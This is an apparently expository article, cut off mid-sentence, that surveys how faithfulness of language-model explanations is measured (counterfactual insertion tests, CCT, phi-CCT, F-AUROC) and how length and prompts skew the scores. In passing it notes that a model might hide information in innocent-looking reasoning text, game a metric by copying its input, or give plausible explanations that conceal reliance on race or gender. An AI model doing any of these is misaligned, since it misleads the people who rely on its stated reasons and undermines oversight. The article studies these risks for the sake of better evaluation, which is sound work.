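# Evaluating free-text model explanations: faithfulness metrics and their sensitivity to length, prompts and format

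## Free-text explanations and what it means for them to be faithful

A free-text explanation is a prose passage that gives the reasons for an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write such explanations on request, and often write them well, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that did. Researchers in natural language processing have built several metrics that try to measure faithfulness. They also study the metrics themselves, for instance to see whether a score rises merely because the explanation is longer.

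In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give language models short patient descriptions and ask for a diagnosis. One describes a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not angina, normal cholesterol, normal blood pressure and a normal resting electrocardiogram. Suppose a model answers that he does not have heart disease, and gives his normal cholesterol and blood pressure as the reason. A doctor would find nothing odd in this explanation. Now suppose the description makes him twenty years older but is otherwise unchanged, and the model switches to a diagnosis of heart disease. Age must have affected the model's answer, but the explanation left it out. The normal readings may also have affected it, but a doctor could not tell from the explanation alone how much they did, or whether they did at all.

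### Forms of explanation, and when the model writes them

In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets of human-written explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) distinguish free-text explanations from *highlights*, which are words, phrases or sentences of the input that explain a prediction. Their example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In the premise, a white race dog is running on the track, while in the hypothesis it is running around his yard, so the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight can only mark words in those two sentences, perhaps "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", supplies background knowledge that is missing from the input and is needed to see why those words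 conflict.

This freedom makes faithfulness harder to measure. A highlight marks particular input words as important to the answer, so a researcher can delete those words and see whether the model becomes less confident in its answer, or keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same. As Sun notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can do this with free text, because the explanation is not part of the input. Tests for free text therefore have to be less direct.

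The order of writing matters too. Write x for the input, y for the answer and e for the explanation. In Sun's formulas, slightly relettered here, a *predict-then-explain* system works like this:

y ~ p(y | x), then e ~ p(e | x, y)

The model draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the input alone, and then draws an explanation from a distribution that depends on both the input and the answer. An *explain-then-predict* system goes the other way round:

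e ~ p(e | x), then y ~ p(y | x, e)

An explanation that comes after the answer is *post-hoc*, so it cannot have influenced the answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. The answer can depend on this text but does not have to, because x still appears beside e in the last formula, and a model may get everything it needs from x. Chains of thought also serve as explanations, but Sun points out that researchers introduced them mainly to make models more accurate.

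In practice, the two orders can differ very little. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) give a model twenty worked examples followed by a new problem, and they change the order by swapping the label line and the explanation line. Models that reason at length before answering can produce a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a short explanation for the user. That final explanation is post-hoc even though a chain of thought came before the answer. Mayne and colleagues test the traces separately from the explanations that users see.

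### Faithful, plausible, correct

Most of this literature uses the definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Either can occur without the other. For example, a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations how to comment on a model's decisions will tend to sound like a person explaining something, but its output may have nothing to do with how the model reached the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry particularly about courts, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, may take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could then be the worst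 case. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, add that such an explanation can hide a model's reliance on race or gender and leave users thinking that the model is harmless.

Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition by Camburu under which a faithful explanation should not be confused with a sound argument for the answer. The sentence about race tracks is a sound argument. If a model answered "contradiction" because hypotheses containing the word "yard" usually carried that label in its training data, the same sentence would still be true and relevant, but it would be unfaithful. If the model instead wrote that it had relied on the word "yard", its explanation would be faithful, though a bad argument for the answer.

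Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided gold labels, since an explanation has to account for wrong answers as well as right ones. They distrust studies that measure how well people perform a task with an explanation's help, and illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflected nothing about how the model decided.

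They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. If one counter-example were enough to reject a method, every method would have to be rejected. They instead want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given neighbourhood of inputs, and to ask whether that is enough for the intended use. A metric that returns a number between 0 and 1 provides such a measure only if more faithful explanations score higher, and showing that they do takes separate evidence.

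### Describing the decision and taking part in it

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Explanatory faithfulness* means that the explanation reflects the model's decision-making process. *Causal faithfulness* also requires the answer to depend on the generated text. A post-hoc explanation cannot meet this requirement because it is generated after the answer, but it can still be faithful in the explanatory sense.

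Researchers test causal dependence by cutting the reasoning text short or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the final answer changes. They usually test explanatory faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the explanation accounts for the effect on the answer.

Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure whether a model's answer causally depends on its written reasoning separately from whether that reasoning accurately describes the factors behind the answer. First, a capable model may solve a growing range of tasks without needing to write out its reasoning. Its answers to those tasks will then not depend on its chain of thought, even if that text describes the relevant factors accurately. Second, an answer can depend on reasoning that tells a human reader nothing true, because the model's usage may drift from the ordinary sense of its words, or pressure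 during training may lead it to hide information in innocent-looking text.

### Why every metric is a proxy

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they cannot look inside a model and read off its reasons. For many models they have the weights and can record every computation, but they have no reliable way to translate those computations into the kind of reasons an explanation states. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that nobody can supply the correct answers needed to learn such a translation. Human judgement cannot fill the gap either, so researchers measure something observable that should accompany faithfulness, and hope that it does.

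Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions behind that hope. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Others assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of highlights tend to assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

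In the heart-disease case, going from "the answer changed when the age changed" to "the explanation should mention age" assumes that the model weighs everything else about the two men alike. But the greater age may make the model attend to the chest pain, which it had ignored in the younger man. An explanation of the new diagnosis that cites the chest pain would then be at least partly accurate, yet a test that checks only for age would mark it as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, list this shift of focus among the known limitations of input edits, and argue that existing tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They also note that when a single explanation is tested, a pass is provisional in a way that a failure is not, because an edit that nobody has tried yet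 may expose an inconsistency.

The missing ground truth makes it just as hard to judge the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes that a good metric should usually rank the more faithful of two explanations higher. Testing this requires pairs whose correct order is already known, and knowing the order seems to require a metric that everyone trusts.

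### The four parts of a metric

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes a metric as a function F(x, y, e, M) that takes an input, an answer, an explanation and a model and returns a real number. This notation is compact, but it leaves implicit several choices that affect the number. M includes the model's instructions, and therefore the wording of the request for an explanation. F includes whatever interprets the explanation. When checking a metric, it helps to make four parts explicit.

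One is the change that the experimenter makes to the input or the reasoning text, which can be as small as a single inserted adjective. Mayne and colleagues prefer to compare real records from the same dataset that differ in at most two features, because they think random insertions produce inputs unlike those a model would normally receive. They also warn that if the second input differs too much from the first, predicting the model's answer requires knowing the model's beliefs about the world, which the explanation was not meant to provide.

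The explanation also depends on the *request*, the text that asks the model for it. "Explain your answer in one sentence" and "list every factor you considered" are both reasonable requests, but a model might name only the patient's cholesterol in reply to the first, and would probably name his age along with everything else in reply to the second. If the explanation is post-hoc, the decision about the patient is the same in both cases. Siegel and colleagues caution that sample explanations included in a prompt for the model to imitate can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does.

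The *reader* is the person, program or language model that turns prose into something a formula can use. A program that searches for the letters "age" will miss "he is still fairly young" and will find a match in "average". Siegel and colleagues search for the inserted word or its stem, and they acknowledge that this ignores synonyms and how the explanation uses the word. Mayne and colleagues use a second language model as the reader. It is given the explanation and has to predict what the first model will answer about a different patient. This handles paraphrase better, but it also makes the score depend on how capable the second model is.

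The *formula* comes last. Suppose an experimenter has altered the age in a hundred descriptions and collected an explanation for each. She could report how often the explanations mention age when the answer changed, or compare that share with the share when the answer stayed the same. If every explanation mentions age, the explanations get a perfect score under the first formula, but under the second they fail to distinguish cases where the answer changed from cases where it didn't.

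Another division, from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), splits a metric into the comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one and how it aggregates them. The paper argues that choosing among the options is not a neutral measurement decision. But this division takes the explanation as given and leaves out the request for it. That is a serious omission for free text, because the same model can explain the same answer in very different words.

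### Judging the instrument

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) borrows reliability and validity, the two main standards psychologists use to assess tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly. *Reliability* is consistency under repeated measurement. One can test it by running the metric twice and correlating the results, checking whether different portions of the test data agree, or comparing the verdicts of different raters. Agreement between raters matters whenever a person or a language model reads the explanations, because if two readers differ over whether an explanation mentions age, the score depends partly on the reader. *Validity* means that the score measures what it claims to measure. A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that counts the words in an explanation returns the same figure every time,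 but it measures length rather than faithfulness.

*Gaming* a metric means raising its score without making the explanation more faithful. Siegel and colleagues note that if a test checks only whether the explanation mentions the word that changed the answer, a model can game it simply by repeating the entire input, which always contains that word. A model that habitually restates the question before explaining itself will get part of the same benefit, even if no one intends it.

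A *sanity check* tests the metric itself by checking for a result that any valid metric must give. Such checks partly get around the missing ground truth. Nobody knows exactly how faithful a particular explanation is, but it is clear whether some alterations must raise faithfulness, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the explanations in a test set are swapped for explanations of other inputs, the average score should fall. If a sentence about the weather is added to each explanation, the score should not rise. Other checks replace the trained model with one that has random weights. Failing such a check is strong evidence against a metric, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because each check probes only one fault. For example, the mention test can be defeated by verbatim repetition, yet it would very likely pass the swapping check, since an explanation of another input would seldom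 contain the inserted word.

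## Testing whether an explanation mentions the word that changed the answer

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the *Counterfactual Test* (CT), which adds a word to a model's input to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the explanation of the new answer should mention the added word.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, white shirt and black bow tie playing an instrument with the rest of his symphony around him. The hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral", meaning that the hypothesis may or may not be true, and explains that not all men are tall. The experimenters then insert "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis and run the model again. The answer changes to "contradiction", presumably because the man's suit is black, and the new explanation is "A man is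 not a tall person." A program searches for the word "blue" in this explanation, doesn't find it, and marks the explanation as unfaithful.

The test judges only the second explanation, since the model wrote the first one without seeing "blue". If the answer had stayed "neutral", we would have learned nothing about faithfulness from the result, as Sun notes. "A man is not a tall person" fails because it omits "blue", not because it makes little sense, since "A man is not a tall blue person" makes no more sense and would pass.

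### The first results

Inserting most words doesn't change the model's answer, so experimenters have to try many. In the random version of the test, Atanasova and colleagues picked four places in each input and tried four words at each, one at a time. They inserted adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs, drawing both from WordNet, a large database of English words. They also trained a language model to fill short gaps in an input, given the answer that the tested model had predicted. During testing, they gave it a different answer, and it proposed words, such as "blue", that might lead the tested model to that answer.

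The tests used T5-base, a small language model trained to imitate human-written explanations. The four arrangements tested differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was conditioned on an answer. The three datasets were e-SNLI (natural language inference), CoS-E (multiple-choice questions about common sense) and ComVE (pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense).

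In one arrangement on e-SNLI, random insertions changed the answer for 38.85% of test items. The explanation left out the inserted word for 60.39% of those items, or 23.46% of all items. When the researchers pooled the random words with the editor's, the highest share of all items for any arrangement was 37% on e-SNLI, 52% on ComVE and 59% on CoS-E. No arrangement was consistently the most faithful.

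These totals depend on how many insertions the experimenters tried. As Sun describes the calculation, an item counts as unfaithful if at least one inserted word changes the answer but is missing from the explanation, so each extra insertion is another chance to fail. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that trying more words could raise the percentages. They also warn against reading the percentages as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, and say that a model could pass the test on every item and still write unfaithful explanations. The figures are best read as a historical result for one small model and one amount of searching.

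Explanations usually omitted the random words more often than the editor's words. Atanasova and colleagues conjecture this is because the random words are rare in the datasets. If so, the score depends partly on how readily a model writes a particular word, not only on whether it reports its reasons.

The same paper includes an *input reconstruction test*, which checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer on their own. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so a program can extract X and Y and use them as a new premise and hypothesis. For example, the model explained a "neutral" answer with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. On ComVE, the researchers replaced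 the sensible sentence with the explanation. The test found unfaithful explanations for 8 to 10% of e-SNLI items and 23 to 40% of ComVE items. However, the program could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs, and the researchers found no workable rules for CoS-E. The insertion test needs no templates, so it is much easier to apply to new models and tasks.

### Repeating the whole input

A model that repeats its entire input as the explanation gets an unfaithfulness rate of zero on the CT, even though the explanation doesn't show which words mattered. Siegel et al. (2024) argue that a useful explanation has to mention the words that affected the answer and leave out those that didn't.

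They also object to treating impact as all-or-nothing. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, but the CT uses only which answer is most likely. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may therefore count as changing the answer. An insertion that moves it from 1% to 49% has a much larger effect but doesn't count, because another answer is still the most likely.

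Their replacement is the *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT), which uses every insertion and measures how far each one shifts the probabilities. The measure of the shift is the *total variation distance* (TVD). If P and Q are the distributions over answers before and after the insertion, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. A TVD of 0 means that the insertion left the probabilities alone, and a TVD of 1 means that it moved all the probability to answers that previously had none.

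In one example, the premise has three people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama-2 70B, the largest of the three models tested, gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowered "neutral" to 4.9% and raised "contradiction" to 94.4%. Half the sum of the absolute changes in probability is about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which mentions the inserted word.

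In later work, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, added a simpler score, the *phi-CCT*. For each insertion, let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be 1 if the top answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The three scores are then:

- CT = P(M = 1 | D = 1)
- CCT = corr(M, TVD)
- phi-CCT = corr(M, D)

Here "corr" is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Higher is better for all three, although Atanasova and colleagues reported the opposite of the CT, the share of words that explanations failed to mention. Because M takes only two values, the CCT also has a more intuitive form. If p is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word, then

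CCT = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean TVD when mentioned − mean TVD when not mentioned) / SD(TVD)

where SD is the standard deviation. The score is positive only if the words that explanations mention had more impact, on average, than the words they leave out.

The CT and the phi-CCT can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 insertions and 20 of them change the answer. One model's explanations mention 12 of those 20 inserted words and 8 of the other 80. Its CT is 12/20 = 0.6, and its phi-CCT is (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 0.5. Suppose a wordier model mentions 18 of the 20 and 72 of the 80. Its CT is higher, at 0.9, but its phi-CCT is 0 because it mentions 90% of the inserted words whether or not they changed the answer.

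### Llama-2 under both scores

Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They kept e-SNLI and ComVE but replaced CoS-E with ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options each. They tested both orders, predict-then-explain (PE) and explain-then-predict (EP). In the table, CT is the percentage of answer-changing words that the explanations mentioned, or 100 minus the paper's unfaithfulness rate.

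| Llama-2 model and order | CT, e-SNLI | CT, ECQA | CT, ComVE | CCT, e-SNLI | CCT, ECQA | CCT, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PE | 67.5 | 69.6 | 18.7 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 7B, EP | 56.5 | 68.3 | 21.3 | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| 13B, PE | 60.6 | 71.4 | 18.0 | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| 13B, EP | 54.5 | 69.8 | 21.6 | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| 70B, PE | 70.7 | 75.9 | 30.0 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
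| 70B, EP | 62.8 | 71.2 | 30.8 | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful in every row by the CT but close to uninformative by the CCT, on which the e-SNLI explanations do best in all but one row. The paper's examples show why. In an ECQA question about what type of location would have fish for sale, the experimenters inserted "elaborate" before "fish". The model still answered "market", with a TVD of 0.00, yet its explanation used "elaborate" five times because it went through all five options and repeated most of the question for each. The models were imitating twenty of ECQA's human-written explanations, which justify the right option and refute the wrong ones.

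The largest model has the highest CCT on e-SNLI and ComVE, whether it writes the answer or the explanation first. However, on e-SNLI with the answer first, the 13B model scores slightly below the 7B model. The 7B model has low CCT scores on ComVE, but it was barely better than guessing on that task. At every size, writing the explanation first lowered the CCT on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE.

Siegel and colleagues checked whether the results depended on their choice of formula. Using another measure of the distance between distributions made little difference. Switching to a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the shifts and not their size, had a larger effect. For the 70B model with the answer first, e-SNLI still scored highest, but the ComVE score fell from 0.172 to 0.046, which moved it below ECQA, at 0.068.

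### Doing without the probabilities

The CCT needs the probability of every possible answer, which companies do not always provide for their models. Even when the weights are public, extracting these probabilities can be awkward, particularly if the answer comes after a long explanation. The phi-CCT needs only the text of the answers and explanations.

The phi-CCT is a good substitute for the CCT. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues computed the CT, CCT and phi-CCT for 75 models from 13 families, with several datasets and ways of prompting. The phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT (R² = 0.92), whereas the CT accounted for only 9%. Most of what the CCT adds to the CT therefore comes from checking whether explanations also mention words that had no effect, and its finer measure of impact adds little. However, R² measures only how well the two scores agree, and both rely on the same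 insertions and word search, so a fault in the insertions or the search would affect both scores.

The 2025 paper also formalizes the complaint about copying. It calls a metric *α-gameable* if some model can score α on it even when whether its explanations mention a word is statistically independent of whether the word had an impact. The CT is 1-gameable because copying earns the maximum score, while the CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable. This is an improvement, but it covers only strategies that carry no information about impact. A model that can predict which words had an impact could still raise its score in ways that barely help a human reader.

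### What inserting one word can miss

The random insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so they do not test whether explanations report the effect of a verb, a noun or a fact that takes several words to state. Other researchers have changed whole concepts instead. The insertions also seldom change the answer. In the 2025 experiments, which used 20,000 insertions per dataset, only 1.4% of those on ComVE changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, leaving about 280 cases for the CT. The correlations also use the cases where the answer stayed the same, but this makes them sensitive to the length of explanations, which is one reason that Siegel and colleagues also proposed F-AUROC.

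Random insertion also produces odd sentences. One of the 2024 examples turns "A person is in front of a brick wall" into "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall", which changed Llama-2 70B's answer from "entailment" (93.4%) to "neutral" (68.7%). The experimenters had already used another model to judge which insertions made sense and kept only the best 20%, including this one. In 2025 they kept only the top 5%, because a manual check had found that many of the top 20% were still very unnatural. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), a GPT model instead writes 20 coherent insertions for each item.

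More natural sentences make the test more relevant to ordinary use, but each method of producing them also changes which inserted words are scored. Natural insertions may change answers less often than bizarre ones, and explanations may mention them more or less often. A score based on the most natural 5% of insertions is therefore hard to compare with one based on unfiltered words from WordNet.

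Inserting a word can also break ComVE's assumption that exactly one of the two sentences violates common sense. Atanasova and colleagues give the pair "Everyone hates paying taxes" and "Nobody hates paying taxes". When they insert "ardently" before "hates" in the second sentence, it is no longer obvious which sentence is false. Siegel and colleagues reply that they are assessing the explanation, not the accuracy of the answer, and that a model's reasons may matter most when the input is confusing. This seems right, but it leaves open how faithful the same model is on well-formed inputs.

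Redundant reasons cause a subtler error. Suppose the premise is that a woman in a black coat is waiting for a bus, and the hypothesis is that a man in a coat is waiting for a bus. A model will probably be almost certain that this is a contradiction. If an experimenter inserts "white" before "coat" in the hypothesis, that adds a second contradiction, but the probability can hardly rise, so the TVD is close to zero even if the model used the color to reach its answer. If the explanation says that a woman is not a man and that a black coat is not white, the phi-CCT counts the mention of "white" against the explanation. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that changing one word at a time cannot detect such reasons.

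The opposite error occurs when an inserted word changes the answer only by shifting the model's attention, as greater age might in the heart-disease case. Atanasova and colleagues suppose this is rare, especially when words are inserted rather than deleted, but they did not test it. They also think an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, since adding it changed the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank objected that such tests check only consistency. Siegel and colleagues argued in 2024 that if inserting a word shifts the output probabilities, this shows that the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. They added that looking inside the model can fail too. One method used a model's internal activations to detect answers that the model "knows" are untrue, but later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. The shift in probabilities does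 show that the word had an effect, but not what the model did with the word, so an explanation can be wrong about that and still pass.

### What counts as a mention

Siegel and colleagues search only for the inserted word or its stem, so an explanation that uses "cheerful" where the experimenter inserted "joyous" gets no credit. An explanation containing "the horses are joyous, but this is irrelevant" gets full credit for mentioning the word, even though it is a denial that the word mattered. The phi-CCT counts this explanation as a success if the word changed the answer, even though the denial is then false, and as an error if the word didn't, even though the denial is then accurate.

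Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 items by hand and found no paraphrases of inserted words, so they trusted the automatic search. This check supports using the search on T5-base, which they had trained on short explanations that often reuse words from the input. It is weaker support for using the search on current models, which can rephrase a question freely.

For their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues tried having a language model judge whether the explanation treats the word as a reason, but their early results suggested that this was not straightforward and might introduce other kinds of errors. They kept the string search, whose mistakes are at least predictable and reproducible.

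### Training a model on the score

These faults matter more if developers train models to do well on the metric. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or left out one that didn't. Scores on the phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset not used in training.

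They also trained models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still failed to mention the words they could identify as influential. Being able to predict an insertion's effect does not seem to be enough to make a model mention it in an explanation.

The reward differs from the phi-CCT. If 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, a model that never mentioned the inserted word would earn the reward 98.6% of the time, but its phi-CCT would be zero. Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that their models had learned to say less to avoid penalties, or to copy long stretches of the prompt, and concluded that neither explained the gains.

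The models may have learned to report only the kind of reason that the experimenters insert, rather than their reasons in general. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues warned that a model trained on these metrics might produce explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs. Cheah and colleagues tested whether training on inserted random words transferred to phrases that signal a user's bias, and vice versa. Llama3.1-8B showed some transfer from the words to the phrases but none in the other direction, and Qwen3-8B did not show the effect. For now, the large gains are evidence that training can improve how models report particular kinds of insertion, but only weak evidence that it makes their explanations more faithful in general.

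## Why longer explanations score differently on mention-based metrics

A longer explanation usually repeats more of the input, so it tends to mention more of the inserted words, including many that had no effect on the answer. The extra mentions can only raise the CT, because the CT counts only insertions that changed the answer. Their effect on the phi-CCT is harder to predict, because some count for the explanations and some against. The balance depends partly on how many of the insertions changed the answer, which is not a property of the explanations.

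### Explanations as classifiers

Siegel et al. (2025) treat a model's explanations as a *classifier*, meaning anything that sorts cases into two groups. Each insertion is a case. The correct label is whether the insertion changed the model's answer, and mentioning the inserted word counts as predicting that it did. The *true positive rate* (TPR), which is the same quantity as the CT, is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of the other inserted words that they mention.

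In two of their examples, both from Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, an inserted word changed the model's prediction, but only one of the new explanations mentioned that word. In the first, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behavior and asks them to be quiet, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the new explanation was that asking for quiet contradicts the idea of "exultantly enjoying" the trip. In the second, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. Describing the building as "greyish" moved the model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". The explanation mentioned only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, so readers could not have learned from it that the building's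 color mattered, which few would have guessed.

Length affects these metrics only through the two rates. Adding a sentence that restates the question can raise both rates, while adding background knowledge that repeats nothing from the input changes neither.

### How the phi-CCT depends on the mention rate

Write p for the share of insertions that changed the answer, and m for the share of all inserted words that the explanations mention. Then

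m = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The phi-CCT is corr(M, D), where M marks a mention and D a changed answer. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The share of insertions that both changed the answer and received a mention is p × TPR, so the covariance is

cov(M, D) = p × TPR − p × m = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

where the last step substitutes the expression for m. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the same holds for m. Dividing gives

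phi-CCT = (TPR − FPR) × √(p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)))

Siegel and colleagues derive an equivalent formula that replaces p with k, the ratio of answer-changing insertions to all other insertions.

TPR − FPR is how much more often the explanations mention words that mattered than words that didn't. The square root, which depends only on p and m, multiplies this difference. For a given p, the square root is smallest when m is one half, so the same difference gives the lowest score when explanations mention about half of the inserted words.

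The formula also limits the score, because the phi-CCT can reach 1 only if m equals p, which happens when explanations mention every word that mattered and no others. If m is larger than p, the highest possible score is √(p(1 − m) / (m(1 − p))), reached when explanations mention every word that mattered. Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct had a p of 1.4% on ComVE. At that p, a model that mentioned half of the inserted words could not score above 0.12. A low phi-CCT on such a dataset may therefore reflect the length of the explanations more than how well they identify the words that changed the answer.

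### Two explainers in opposite orders

Suppose an experimenter makes 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer. A terse explainer mentions 30 of those 100 words and 45 of the other 900, while a wordy explainer mentions 80 and 450. The wordy explainer scores higher on the CT, with 0.80 against 0.30. But it also mentions a larger share of all the inserted words (m is 0.53, against 0.075 for the terse explainer), so it scores lower on the phi-CCT, with 0.180 against 0.285.

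We now change only the share of insertions that affect the answer, keeping each explainer's TPR and FPR the same.

| Insertions that change the answer | phi-CCT, terse explainer | phi-CCT, wordy explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.285 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.329 | 0.314 |
| 90% | 0.168 | 0.214 |

The gap closes as more insertions change the answer, because more of the wordy explainer's extra mentions are then correct. If 100 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, the wordy explainer makes 50 more correct mentions than the terse one and 405 more mistaken ones. If 500 do, it makes 250 more correct mentions and 225 more mistaken ones, and the two scores are almost equal. The explainers' order reverses once about 56% of insertions change the answer.

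In practice p is nearly always small, so false positives weigh heavily and the phi-CCT favors short explanations. Siegel and colleagues consider this a possible flaw, because p mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of insertions. An editor that looks for words likely to change the answer will produce a larger p than random adjectives do, so a model's score can change even if it writes explanations in the same way.

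The model under test also affects p. If inserted adjectives change a larger model's answer less often, its phi-CCT can fall even though its explanations mention the same share of each kind of word. Anyone comparing phi-CCT scores between models or datasets needs to know p for each.

Whether a terse or a wordy explainer is better depends on who is using the explanation. An auditor checking whether a model relied on an applicant's race would accept many irrelevant mentions to avoid missing that one, but a user who asked for a one-sentence reason would not. The phi-CCT sets a fixed trade-off between misses and false alarms, but that trade-off depends on the test's insertions rather than on what the reader needs.

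### Adding words at random

The model that gave longer explanations might have mentioned extra words at random, or it might have selected them better than chance. We can distinguish these possibilities by calculating how random additions would affect the score.

Suppose a model takes each inserted word that its explanation would have left out and mentions it anyway with probability q, regardless of whether it mattered. The new rates are

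TPR′ = TPR + q(1 − TPR)

FPR′ = FPR + q(1 − FPR)

The CT rises for any q above zero, unless it was already 1. The difference between the rates shrinks to (1 − q)(TPR − FPR). The overall mention rate rises to m′ = m + q(1 − m), and putting these into the formula for the phi-CCT gives

new phi-CCT = old phi-CCT × √((1 − q) × m / m′)

Both 1 − q and m / m′ are below 1, so a positive phi-CCT always falls. If the terse explainer adds half of its unmentioned words in this way, its CT rises from 0.30 to 0.65 and its phi-CCT falls from 0.285 to 0.075. A developer watching only the CT would think the explanations had become twice as good, even though the added words give the reader no new information about the explainer's reasons.

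Randomly leaving words out also lowers a positive phi-CCT, so the metric doesn't simply favor brevity. For a model that can vary how much it says, phi-CCT is usually highest at some level of detail that depends on p.

The wordy explainer's extra mentions carry information about what mattered. If the terse explainer blindly padded its explanations until its FPR matched the wordy one's 0.50, its TPR would be only 0.63 and its phi-CCT 0.079, compared with 0.80 and 0.180 for the wordy explainer. The wordy explainer still scores below the unpadded terse one, but the phi-CCT alone doesn't show whether that is because it picks words badly or because it picks many of them.

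### From one point to a curve

A standard way to compare classifiers that differ in how readily they predict the positive class is to plot an ROC curve, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Here, each way of asking for an explanation gives one point. The terse explainer is at (0.05, 0.30) and the wordy one is at (0.50, 0.80). An explanation that mentions nothing is at (0, 0), and one that copies the whole input is at (1, 1). Explanations whose mentions are unrelated to impact lie on the diagonal between those corners. The ideal is the top left corner, (0, 1).

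Siegel and colleagues turn this picture into a score called *F-AUROC* (faithfulness area under the ROC curve). They ask a model for explanations at several levels of detail and plot a point for each. They then add the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) and draw the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The score is the area of this shape. The point (1, 0) only closes the shape at the bottom right. The first version of their paper defined the score the same way but called it AUROC.

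The straight edges of the hull are legitimate because a model could reach any point on them by mixing two ways of explaining. Suppose the terse and wordy explainers were one model under two instructions. Flipping a coin for each item to choose the instruction would give an FPR of 0.275 and a TPR of 0.55, halfway along the line between the two points.

With only one point besides the corners, the area is

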